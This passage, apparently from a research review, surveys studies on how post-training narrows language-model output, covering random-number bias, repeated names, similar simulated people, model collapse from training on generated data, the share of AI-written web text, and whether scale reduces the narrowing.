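Variety is easier to judge in random numbers than in stories, because only the numbers have a known correct distribution. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked several models for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four post-trained versions.

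All the post-trained versions gave 7 far too often, and Meta's own version gave it most of the time. By a standard measure, their answers were about ten or more times farther from an even spread than the base model's. The version with only supervised fine-tuning was the least affected. The base model's most frequent answer was also 7, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference, which people share. Hu and colleagues cite a similar finding for names, that Mistral-7B-Instruct chose Avery 40 times more often than its frequency in the US population would suggest.

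West and Potts raised the temperature of each 8-billion-parameter post-trained model until its next-token entropy at least matched the base model's. The numbers it generated were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, because much of the extra probability went to invalid answers.

When the prompt asked for ten numbers at once, the overall frequencies became much more even, but the post-trained models repeated numbers too rarely. A random sequence of this kind most often contains three repeats, and only about one in 650 contains none. The base models also produced three repeats most often, while every post-trained version most often produced none. The same model can therefore repeat itself too much across separate requests (R above 1) and too little within one list (R below 1).

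Predictability directly hurts a model's performance in games. In a version of hide and seek, the model picked one of seven hiding places, and an opponent who knew the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. A perfectly random hider would win about 86% of rounds. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 75.5%, the version with only supervised fine-tuning won 53.1%, and the other three versions won between 31% and 35%. West and Potts point out that poor play in competitive and deceptive settings may be good for safety.

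They also ran poetry contests on four topics, with five poems each from the base model and two post-trained versions. Human judges picked a base model poem as the most original in all four contests, as their favourite in one, and as the most pleasant in none. Their preferences correlated slightly negatively with originality (−0.08) and positively with pleasantness (0.34). The contests were small, but they suggest how training on preferences could favour agreeable poems over original ones.

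### Simulated people who think alike

Variety also matters when researchers use models in place of human subjects. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) asked whether a simulated population resembles a group of people with different ideas or one person answering many times. They tested five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. One model in each pair had gone through preference training, using judgements from people or other models.

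In their first task, each simulated person chose the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, twice per word. Among real people, one person's two choices for a word tend to be closer together than two different people's choices, because each person has their own associations. A score based on the gap between these two distances was 15.82 for real people. If all the simulated people drew their answers from the same distribution, the gap would be close to zero.

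No model came near the human score. Preference training lowered the score further, but only by about 0.5 on average, which is small compared with 15.82, so most of the shortfall existed before preference training. Nearly all of the comparison models had already had some instruction tuning, so the study can't show whether that or pretraining was responsible. In the Gemma pair, however, preference training did not reduce variety when the researchers varied the temperature.

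The second task used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model used the answers to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one concept of the same thing. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Most language models scored lower on both, and they generally showed no comparable rise for politicians. The simulated people disagreed with one another at least as often as real people do, but their disagreements did not form consistent groups, so they looked more like noise than differences of opinion.

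Murthy and colleagues tried to make simulated individuals more varied by describing each one's age, race, occupation and home town. Unrelated or scrambled sentences at the start of the prompt increased variety more than these descriptions did. Such sentences may raise a diversity score without making the simulated population more realistic.

### One model repeating itself, and many models agreeing

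*Artificial Hivemind* tested whether people can get more variety by asking the same model again or by trying a different one. It used 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 25 models.

The first finding is that individual models often repeat themselves. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8. The study then used a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which removes more of the unlikely tokens when the model is more confident. Answers became less repetitive, but 61% of the similarity scores were still above 0.8.

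The study also found that different models give similar answers. Average similarity between models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from unrelated companies. The 50 most similar answers to each prompt came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one model if each model had its own distinct ideas. Two models from Alibaba produced the same motto for a page about wealth and self-help, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

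If each model only repeated itself, a user could recover variety by combining several models, but this is less effective because different models also produce similar output. The similarity could come from shared training data or from training on one another's output, but the study did not test either explanation.

The caution about similarity scores at the start of this report applies to both findings. The study measured how narrow current models were but did not compare them with their base versions, so it does not show how much post-training narrowed them.

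Some repeated names were shared across models, and others were specific to one. Elara and Elias recurred across models from several companies and in all four languages, while Tiber recurred only in Gemma 3's English stories.

### Narrow defaults and narrow abilities

A model that always calls its heroine Elara may still be able to produce thousands of other names. If so, a better prompt should recover that variety. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested this by comparing several ways of asking for names.

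Telling models to avoid clichéd names did not make the names more varied. With or without the instruction, a model's most common name went to 21–23% of its characters on average. The chance that two characters shared a name rose by about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

Forbidding each model's 20 most common names worked better, cutting the chance of a shared name from 7.3% to about 1.6%, but it had side effects. New favourites appeared, such as Hemlock in Gemma's stories, and the share of English names found in an American register of real names fell from 52% to 20%. The study describes the ban as displacing repetition, not removing it, which understates how much repetition fell.

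The most effective methods had the model write the story with blanks for the names, then use verbalized sampling to propose five sets of names. This cut the chance of a shared name by 89% on average. Filling in the blanks without proposing alternatives was much less reliable, and Elara remained the most common name in 8 of 19 models. Keeping a running count of names and rejecting any that had become too common reduced the chance to 0.4%, the same as if names were drawn at random from about 250 equally common ones. Of the English names this produced, 44% were in the register, not far below the original 52%. The full method used 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request.

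Most of the missing variety in names was recoverable, but the stories otherwise hardly changed. The variety of wording stayed almost constant, and the average similarity between stories fell by only 0.013 with a milder form of the running count. The method fixes one visible symptom, and it is unknown whether a similar procedure would work for plots.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* is more pessimistic and concludes that changing how a model is used cannot fix the narrowing on its own. But its main test only prevented the Think models from writing out their reasoning. Variety barely changed on almost every task, while accuracy on problems with checkable answers dropped, by as much as 32% on the hardest. The narrowing therefore doesn't come from the reasoning format. The experiment provides little evidence about better prompts, and the results for names count against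 such a broad conclusion.

Some training damages a model's ability to take different sides, even when instructed to. Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of questions about values. They distinguish "default collapse", where a model rarely offers the other side unprompted, from a loss of steerability, where it fails to take the other side even when told to. By the end of training on one-sided examples, Llama 3.1 could almost never follow instructions for both sides of the same question. The loss spread to questions about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of training.

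The ability faded in stages. Some partly trained models could no longer pick the opposing answer from two options but could still argue for it in their own words. Further training weakened their ability to argue for it too. A short run of the recognition training described in the previous section then raised Llama's steerability from near zero to over 90% on new questions. This quick recovery suggests that one-sided training had suppressed the ability without erasing it. However, the gain may have been inflated because the recognition questions were worded much like the steering instructions.

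Developers don't usually train a chatbot this hard towards one side, so these experiments show what extreme training can do, not how steerable current products are. Together with the results for names, they suggest that prompting can recover a good deal of variety after ordinary post-training, but may fail on topics where training pushed hard in one direction.

### When less variety is better

A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, so a model that gives 16 different answers is usually wrong at least 15 times. Post-training can therefore reduce variety by reducing mistakes. On tasks with checkable answers, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* separated this loss from the loss of variety among correct answers.

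| Task | Share of the lost variety that was also missing among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable requirements | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all of the apparent loss of variety therefore came from removing wrong programs, which is what users want. But on a separate measure of program structure, the Think model's correct programs were more alike than the base model's.

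Variety among attempts is somewhat useful even when a problem has a single right answer. On the grade-school mathematics problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points. The Think model gained only 0.4 points, partly because it was already right 93% of the time and partly because its answers were nearly identical. On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct with one attempt each (87.7% to 81.2%) but fewer with 16 attempts each (95.7% to 98.2%).

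Agreement among a model's answers is harmful when the most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around popular misconceptions, every model was less accurate when its most common answer out of 16 was used than when it answered once.

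## What happens when models train on model output

The causes of narrowing described so far operate within a single model. They would matter more if its output became training data for the next model, because each new model would learn from a narrower sample of what people write or draw. This kind of model collapse happens reliably in experiments where generated data replace human data. When developers keep the human data and add generated data, the damage is usually limited. Much of the dispute about model collapse comes from these differences in set-up, and some from disagreement about what counts as collapse.

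### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Draw n numbers from a normal distribution, fit a normal distribution to them, draw n new numbers from the fit, and repeat. Maximum likelihood estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so on average this estimate is too low by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After t rounds,

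expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^t · original variance

With n = 100, 100 rounds leave 0.99^100 of the variance, or about 37%. With n = 1,000, the same loss takes 1,000 rounds.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, and the expected variance then never changes. Even so, the fitted variance tends to zero. Each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1, and the product of many such factors usually shrinks. If the factor is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5, for example, one of each leaves 0.75. The average over all runs holds up only because a few runs end with an enormous variance. For n = 100, the share of the original variance that remains is:

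| Rounds | Maximum likelihood, average | Maximum likelihood, median run | Unbiased, average | Unbiased, median run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 100% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 100% | 36% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.004% | 100% | 0.6% |

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) and *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez et al., 2024) both prove that when models are repeatedly trained on model output, the variance of that output goes to zero, even when the estimate is unbiased. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) reports that biased estimates, including maximum likelihood, make this loss of variance worse.

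Rare events disappear first. When the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, values more than one original standard deviation from the mean are about three times rarer, but values more than three of those standard deviations away are about 3,800 times rarer.

The same thing happens when the outputs are separate answers instead of numbers. Suppose each model copies the answer frequencies in a sample of 1,000 answers from the model before it. An answer that people give once in 1,000 times has a 37% chance of being absent from the first sample, while one they give once in 100 times has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. An absent answer gets a probability of zero and can't come back. Eventually only one answer remains, and Shumailov and colleagues note that each answer's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability.

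Two draws from the new model come from the same training example with probability 1/n, so the chance that two answers differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round on average, just as the variance was. In the earlier example, two people gave different answers 70% of the time. If the model starts at that level and each round uses 100 samples, the chance that two of its answers differ falls to about 26% after 100 rounds. The collision ratio R, introduced at the start of this report, is then about 2.5.

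These examples assume that every model fits its sample as well as possible. Shumailov and colleagues describe two sources of error in real models besides finite samples. A model may be unable to represent the data, and training may not find the best fit the model is capable of. These errors can put probability on things that people never produce, so repeated training doesn't have to narrow output in every respect.

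### Language and image models fed their own output

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue every 64-token block with another 64 tokens, and trained the next model on the continuations. They measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so lower is better. When they kept none of the original text after the first generation, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation, perplexity rose only slightly, though these models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

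Later generations of models produced more text to which the original model assigned a high probability, but also more text that it would never have produced. The output became more typical and developed strange errors at the same time. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Shumailov and colleagues generated the training text using beam search with five candidates, which discards variety before any retraining happens, so their experiment can't show how much of the drift comes from retraining alone. Repetition, a known fault of beam search, doesn't fully explain the drift, because later models did even worse when they penalised repeated phrases during generation.

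Alemohammad and colleagues compared ways of sampling from image models. They trained StyleGAN2 on 70,000 photographs of faces and a diffusion model on 60,000 handwritten digits. They then trained each later model from scratch on the same number of images generated by the previous one. They measured quality by the share of generated images that resembled real ones, and variety by the share of real images that the generated set covered.

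With ordinary sampling, quality and variety both declined within five generations. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the generated faces grew stronger with each round of retraining. Since the generator caused this pattern, retraining can evidently amplify a model's own flaws as well as remove unusual content.

They then reduced the sampling variance in each generation, using the truncation trick with ψ = 0.7 for the faces and guidance for the digits. This kept quality high but made variety fall faster. By the tenth generation, digits generated without guidance were illegible, while those generated with mild guidance were still realistic but had contracted around a single example of each numeral.

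In the bell curve example, if each generation samples with a fraction λ of its fitted variance, the variance shrinks by an extra factor of λ per round. With λ = 0.9, this leaves 35% of the variance after ten rounds. Finite-sample error alone takes about 100 rounds to do the same when n = 100. Larger samples reduce finite-sample error but not the shrinkage from λ. The sampling rules and preference training described earlier could therefore matter more for collapse than the size of the training set.

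Selecting outputs for quality also reduces variety if people keep picking the same kind of output. Gwern (2022) points out in *Model Collapse Won't Happen* that people share good outputs and label bad ones, which teaches future models the difference. This should protect quality, but it may not protect variety, because no one can tell from a single output that the set is too uniform.

### Keeping the old data

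Replacing all human data with generated data is unusual. Old books and web pages remain available when a new model comes out, as Gwern also argues. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer et al., 2024) compared replacement with accumulation, where each model trains on the original data plus the output of every earlier model.

The experiments trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Loss on held-out stories rose with each generation under replacement but stayed level or fell under accumulation. This held for every model size and at temperatures of 0.3 and 1, although loss under replacement rose faster at the lower temperature. A level loss is fairly good evidence that variety survived, because loss rises sharply when a model gives very low probability to text that appears in the held-out stories. But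 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data were themselves model output and may have had little rare material to lose.

Accumulating data also makes the training set larger, which could have explained the result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the training set grew just as fast but contained only generated stories. This slowed the deterioration, but only keeping the original data prevented it.

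They explain this with linear regression, where each model fits a line to data and its predictions, plus noise, become the next model's data. With T examples per round, d inputs and noise variance σ², the first model's expected error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). Replacement adds that same amount of error in every round. With accumulation, the i-th batch makes up 1/i of the data, so its noise adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total expected error stays below about 1.64 times the first model's.

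| Rounds | Replacement | Growing set of generated data only | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The numbers are multiples of the first model's error. Only accumulation has an upper limit.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) derives a similar limit for the bell curve. If the process starts with n real samples and keeps every sample, the expected variance never falls by more than a fraction 2/n, even if all later samples are generated. With n = 100, at least 98% of the variance remains on average, compared with 37% after 100 rounds of replacement.

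Accumulation slows the damage but doesn't reverse it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained VAEs on photographs of celebrities. With replacement, the VAEs ended up producing essentially one face. With accumulation, the faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared, and the error kept rising slowly. Alemohammad and colleagues also found a slow decline when they kept all 70,000 real faces and added 70,000 generated ones each generation. A few generations of decline don't show whether the error has an upper limit for such models, because it would rise at first even if it later leveled off.

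In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) showed that, under standard assumptions, accumulation avoids collapse for maximum-likelihood training in general, even as the human share of the data approaches zero, provided that the number of samples grows slowly with the number of rounds. They also constructed artificial cases where those assumptions don't hold and collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

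### When a fixed share of the data is wrong

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion, that as little as 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Their main case is also a regression. A share p of the examples comes from a source that follows a slightly wrong rule, and c² measures how wrong it is. When the number of examples n is large compared with the number of inputs d, the error is about

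σ² · d/n + p² · c²

More data shrinks only the first term, so the error cannot fall below a certain level unless developers remove nearly all the synthetic examples.

The floor can be too low to notice. If σ² and c² are both 1, a synthetic share of 10% gives a floor of 0.01, and a share of 1% gives 0.0001. The floor at 1% equals the ordinary error of a model with 10,000 examples per input, so a developer would notice it only with a very large training set. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites 0.1% for the same phenomenon. Neither figure is a threshold, since any fixed share, however small, creates a floor.

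The result assumes that c² stays fixed as the training set grows. That is reasonable for old text from a weak model, but less so if the generators improve along with the models trained on their output. Dohmatob and colleagues also define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from the one the model should learn, so the argument applies equally to a fixed share of misleading human text.

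They tested the idea by training GPT-2 models on simple stories. Moderate amounts of generated text slowed improvement. The researchers expected an eventual plateau but did not observe one. In their theory, larger models suffer more from poor synthetic data until they have enough parameters to fit the training set exactly, after which greater size can help. Among GPT-2 models trained only on generated stories, larger ones did better with fewer than 10 billion tokens and worse with more than 30 billion.

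### What counts as a collapse

Some of these results conflict partly because researchers define "model collapse" differently. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) criticise an earlier version of Shumailov and colleagues' paper for using several definitions, some of them contradictory. That version describes early collapse as the loss of the distribution's tails and late collapse as convergence to a distribution that hardly resembles the original. Schaeffer and colleagues say its language-model experiment uses yet another definition.

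Gerstgrasser and colleagues identified four meanings of "model collapse": error that grows without limit, convergence on one or a few modes, convergence on uniform output, and amplification of earlier models' flaws. Only convergence on one or a few modes is clearly hyper-typical. Uniform output, in which every possibility is equally likely, would be over-dispersed.

The loss of glasses from the celebrity faces is early collapse by Shumailov and colleagues' definition, but not if collapse means error that grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a more practical standard, under which a model has collapsed if its error is much larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data. An error bound does not directly measure how much rare material a model has lost, which is what matters for variety.

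### Fresh human data in every batch

Later web crawls contain both new human writing and generated text, usually without labels to tell them apart. Turgeman and Tirer analysed this mixture in 2026. In each round of their model, a fraction α of the new samples comes from the latest fitted bell curve and the rest from the real distribution. The next fit uses all the data so far and treats every sample alike.

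They proved that the fit converges to the truth exactly when this sum is infinite:

Σ (1 − α_t) · (size of batch t / size of all data after batch t)

Each term is the share of the whole collection that arrives as fresh real data in round t. Any constant real share of each batch is enough, even 1%. With equal batches, that share can even shrink towards zero if it does so very slowly. A rate of 1/ln t is slow enough, but 1/√t is too fast.

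This doesn't conflict with Dohmatob and colleagues' floor, because the faulty source in *Strong Model Collapse* never improves. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, the generated samples come from the latest fit, so their errors shrink as the fit improves.

However, convergence can be extremely slow. If less than half of each batch is generated, the squared error of the estimated mean falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data, as with real data alone. Above half, it falls more slowly. The model also assumes that each generation samples from its full fitted distribution. If each generation instead samples with a fraction λ of its fitted variance, as in Alemohammad and colleagues' experiments, the variance eventually settles at (1 − α)/(1 − αλ) of the original, however much data accumulates. The last column below shows this value for λ = 0.5.

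| Generated share of each new batch | Data needed to halve the error, full sampling | Variance that remains, half-variance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 times as much | 86% |
| 50% | Slightly more than 2 times | 67% |
| 75% | 4 times | 40% |
| 90% | 32 times | 18% |
| 99% | About 10¹⁵ times | 2% |

With reduced-variance sampling, fresh human data keep the variance above zero but don't restore it to the human level. If developers could identify generated samples, removing them would solve both problems. Turgeman and Tirer calculated that perfect identification has limited benefit when generated samples are a minority, but can help as much as having about 1,000 times as much data when they make up 90–95% of each batch and the collection has a million samples.

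Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model repeatedly on small photographs. The model improved on its starting point whenever each batch included some real images, but more slowly when there were fewer of them. When only generated images were added, it never improved, but its error stayed bounded. When a large share of the images were generated, improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict. The researchers suggest that their simple model and training method may be responsible.

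Other work is more cautious. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations when there is too little fresh real data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) finds that avoiding it takes more human data than earlier work implied, and that small fixed shares of human data appear insufficient. Both findings are compatible with a proof of eventual convergence, because a model that needs 32 times as much data to halve its error would look collapsed if tested after a few generations.

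By late 2026, the argument that collapse is inevitable was weak, because it assumes that developers discard human data or add almost none. A lasting, partial loss of variety is more plausible, especially if much of the new text comes from models that already write too uniformly. How much variety a leading model would lose is uncertain, because the proofs concern very simple distributions and the experiments used small models.

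### Repeated use without retraining

Output can also converge when people feed a model its own output without training anything. In an experiment by Hintze and colleagues, an image generator drew a picture, a second model described it, and the generator drew a new picture from the description. After many repetitions, the pictures converged on stock scenes.

A short description omits details, and the generator fills the gaps with likely ones. This mechanism differs from model collapse. A bias toward stock scenes that is hardly visible in a single picture is enough to dominate the result after many cycles. Suppose an unusual scene has a 10% chance of becoming a stock scene in each cycle, while a stock scene has only a 1% chance of becoming unusual. If every picture starts out unusual, only 18% are still unusual after 20 cycles, and the share eventually settles at 9%.

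Neither model has changed, so a new prompt restores all the variety the generator had before, whereas after model collapse it would not. The loop is therefore evidence about a model's existing preferences. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) uses repeated generation in this way to look for signs that a model saw a particular item in training, on the theory that memorised material survives the cycles differently from other material. For users, the practical risk is in automated chains where one model's output is the next one's prompt and nobody adds anything new.

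### How much of the web is generated

Model collapse can affect future models only if generated material makes up a substantial part of their training data. The best estimate for web text comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They ran two detectors of AI-generated text on a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often use for training. They corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited (95% credible interval 22.9–24.4%). The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years.

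Other estimates are higher, mainly because they cover only new material. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found signs of AI authorship in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. But only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew cautions that these aren't a random sample of the web. Graphite, a company that tracks online articles, classified 49.9% of new English-language articles in early 2026 as mainly AI-generated. That share has stayed around half since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

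The share among new pages is the closer match to α in Turgeman and Tirer's model, which would put the web near the point where learning starts to slow. Their threshold applies to a bell curve, though, so it isn't a forecast for language models. Many of the pages also contain human writing that a model only edited, which may preserve some of the original variety.

There is some evidence that the web itself is becoming less varied. A study of newly published websites, quoted in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026), estimated that roughly 35% were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. It linked the increase in such sites to less varied meaning and more positive sentiment.

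Developers filter web crawls before training on them and can give some sources more weight. Visokay and colleagues found generated text on 27.5% of pages from the least-connected sites and 11.6% of pages from the most central ones, such as the Internet Archive and large institutions. A developer who favours well-connected sites will therefore train on a smaller share of generated text than the web-wide average, but will also lose some of the unusual human writing that appears only on small sites.

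## Whether the narrowing shrinks as models grow

Larger models usually imitate their data better, so narrow output might fade as models grow. But "larger" can mean more parameters, more or better training data, a lower pretraining loss (the base model's error in predicting text) or more post-training. People also use "scale" loosely for newer releases, regardless of what changed.

Pretraining loss and capability often change together, but not always. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that loss also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. If those two models differ in how varied their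 output is, pretraining loss is unlikely to be the reason.

Models can also improve without growing. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of each year's public data and public training recipe from 2019 to 2025. The newer data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computing power, and the newer recipes helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

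### Lower pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is a base model's average surprise per token, measured here in natural logarithms. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). OpenAI measured the loss on held-out samples of its own code rather than on stories or essays. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. The geometric average probability of the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

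Most of the fall in loss is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

This trend is in some doubt. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's test sample was small, and that the figures may not account for a change after GPT-4 in how its models split text into tokens. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up quickly. If so, the recent pace may not last.

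The argument that hyper-typicality will fade starts from the fact that a base model's loss equals the entropy of the test text plus the forward KL divergence between that text and the model. The entropy is the same for every model, so any fall in loss is an equal fall in divergence. As the divergence approaches zero, the bound given earlier implies that the model's variety approaches that of its data.

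It is hard to tell how far the divergence has shrunk, because nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's code. But if a later model can reach a loss of 0.76, then GPT-4's divergence, at a loss of 0.91, was at least 0.15 nats per token. Over seven tokens this adds up to more than 1, and the bound no longer rules anything out. The argument therefore holds in the limit, but we can't conclude much from it about the variety of a whole page.

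A lower loss may also reduce variety. Base models tend to be too varied, as Zucchet and Linderman showed, and better pretraining should mostly remove this surplus. A better base model could therefore be both less varied than a worse one and closer to people. Better pretraining might still help indirectly, since developers would have less need for truncation if sampling from the full distribution rarely produced nonsense.

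It is uncertain how much we can learn about prose from a loss measured on code, but one result is reassuring for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how capability changes when loss stays the same, and got similar answers using loss on code, web text or other pretraining data.

More training data should also help, but only by bringing a model's output closer to the variety in those data. Patel and Han's newer collections came partly from better filtering, which can remove unusual writing along with junk. They scored their models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, which would not reveal a loss of variety. The best evidence for more data is still Skobelev and colleagues' survey experiment, but its models learned from human answers to the same kind of question, which is a much more direct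 remedy than another trillion words of web text.

### More post-training

Most users never see a base model's output. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. A company could therefore achieve very low pretraining loss and still release a model with repetitive output, such as the same joke for every user who asks for one.

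Suppose pretraining succeeded completely, so that the base model gives two answers equally often, as people do. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, a 55% majority of judges made a model give one answer 88% of the time, which would raise the collision ratio R from 1 to 1.58. This calculation does not depend on the number of parameters. A larger model might even be narrower than a small one, because it can fit the narrow target more exactly.

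Greater knowledge doesn't guarantee varied output either. Hu and colleagues describe models that are told a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The models can repeat that figure, but when they simulate tosses, the probabilities they sample from don't match it. So a model could learn exactly how often people give each answer to a question and still give the most common one nearly every time.

Post-training also accounts for a large part of recent progress. Ivanov estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model loss, capability still grew 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35–75%). Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits to pretraining loss as a safety measure. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that such limits would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Pretraining loss would then stop falling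 while companies did more of the training that tends to narrow output.

Unlike these figures, the stage-by-stage measurements of Olmo 3 measure variety directly. Most stages reduced it, but one slightly increased it. So more post-training of the current kind usually reduces variety, but what the training rewards matters more than how long it lasts. Rewarding rare good answers, for instance, could increase variety.

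### More parameters

*NoveltyBench* (2025) compared models of different sizes on requests with many acceptable answers, such as rolling an imaginary 20-sided die. It uses 100 prompts its developers chose by hand and 1,000 from real chat logs. According to *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025), each model answers every prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. Roughly equivalent answers are grouped together, and the novelty score is the number of groups. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the developers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers to establish what counts as equivalent.

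The most varied models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest members of their families. Larger models gave fewer distinct answers.

Small models also make more mistakes, so some of this variety could be worthless. To account for this, NoveltyBench has a second score that combines variety with quality. It assumes a user who, after each answer, asks for another with a fixed probability, called patience. A reward model rates each new answer, and repeats of earlier answers score zero.

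Suppose a large model has two distinct answers worth 9 points each, a small model has six worth 6 points each, and both give their distinct answers first. A user with no patience sees one answer, so the large model scores 9 and the small one 6. With a patience of 0.8, the expected totals are 16.2 for the large model and 22.1 for the small one. The small model scores higher once patience exceeds about 0.6.

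The actual results followed this pattern. Larger models did better when only one answer counted, but their scores fell faster as patience rose, and smaller models could overtake them. The small models' extra variety was therefore probably not all junk.

Hu and colleagues cite similar results from a second line of research, on "epistemic diversity", the range of claims about the real world in a model's answers. It found that language models offered a narrower range than a simple web search. Hu and colleagues summarize both lines of research as showing that larger models "can" be less diverse than smaller ones, not that they always are.

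Comparing finished models can't show that parameter count causes differences in narrowing, because developers don't necessarily give every model in a family the same post-training and often train the small ones by distillation. A fairer test would train models of different sizes the same way and then compare them.

Skobelev and colleagues' 2026 survey experiment comes close to this, although both models were small. Before fine-tuning, the larger of the two Qwen3.5 models gave much less varied answers than the smaller one, as in NoveltyBench. After both were fine-tuned on the same human answers, their variety was close to the human level. The larger model's narrowness therefore came from its earlier training, not from an inability to represent varied answers. In West and Potts's random-number test, post-training narrowed the output of both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of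 Llama 3.1.

Size does seem to help when users explicitly ask for variety. Verbalized sampling, for example, helped larger models more than smaller ones. So a large model may give less varied answers than a small one by default, but more varied answers when prompted for variety. The evidence doesn't support the claim that adding parameters alone will make default answers more varied, and for released models it weakly suggests the opposite.

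### Newer language models

Release date mixes all of these changes together, but it is what matters to anyone asking whether this year's models are better than last year's. They are better on at least one task, which is simulating people who seek help with programming. *Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) had language models play these users and compared their behaviour with 5,000 real conversations. The study grouped the real conversations into clusters of similar behaviour and measured the share of clusters that contained at least one simulated user.

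| Model playing the user | Real behaviours covered, ordinary prompt | Divergence from real users, ordinary prompt | Real behaviours covered, sampled traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0.64 | 73% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39% | 0.61 | 78% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 40% | 0.61 | 78% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46% | 0.59 | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 0.52 | 78% |

Coverage more than doubled between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, but Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL divergence, fell by only about a fifth. The two can change by different amounts because a behaviour counts as covered if even one simulated user shows it, though it may be common among real people. Newer models were not always better, as Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 covered less than the older and cheaper GPT-5-mini.

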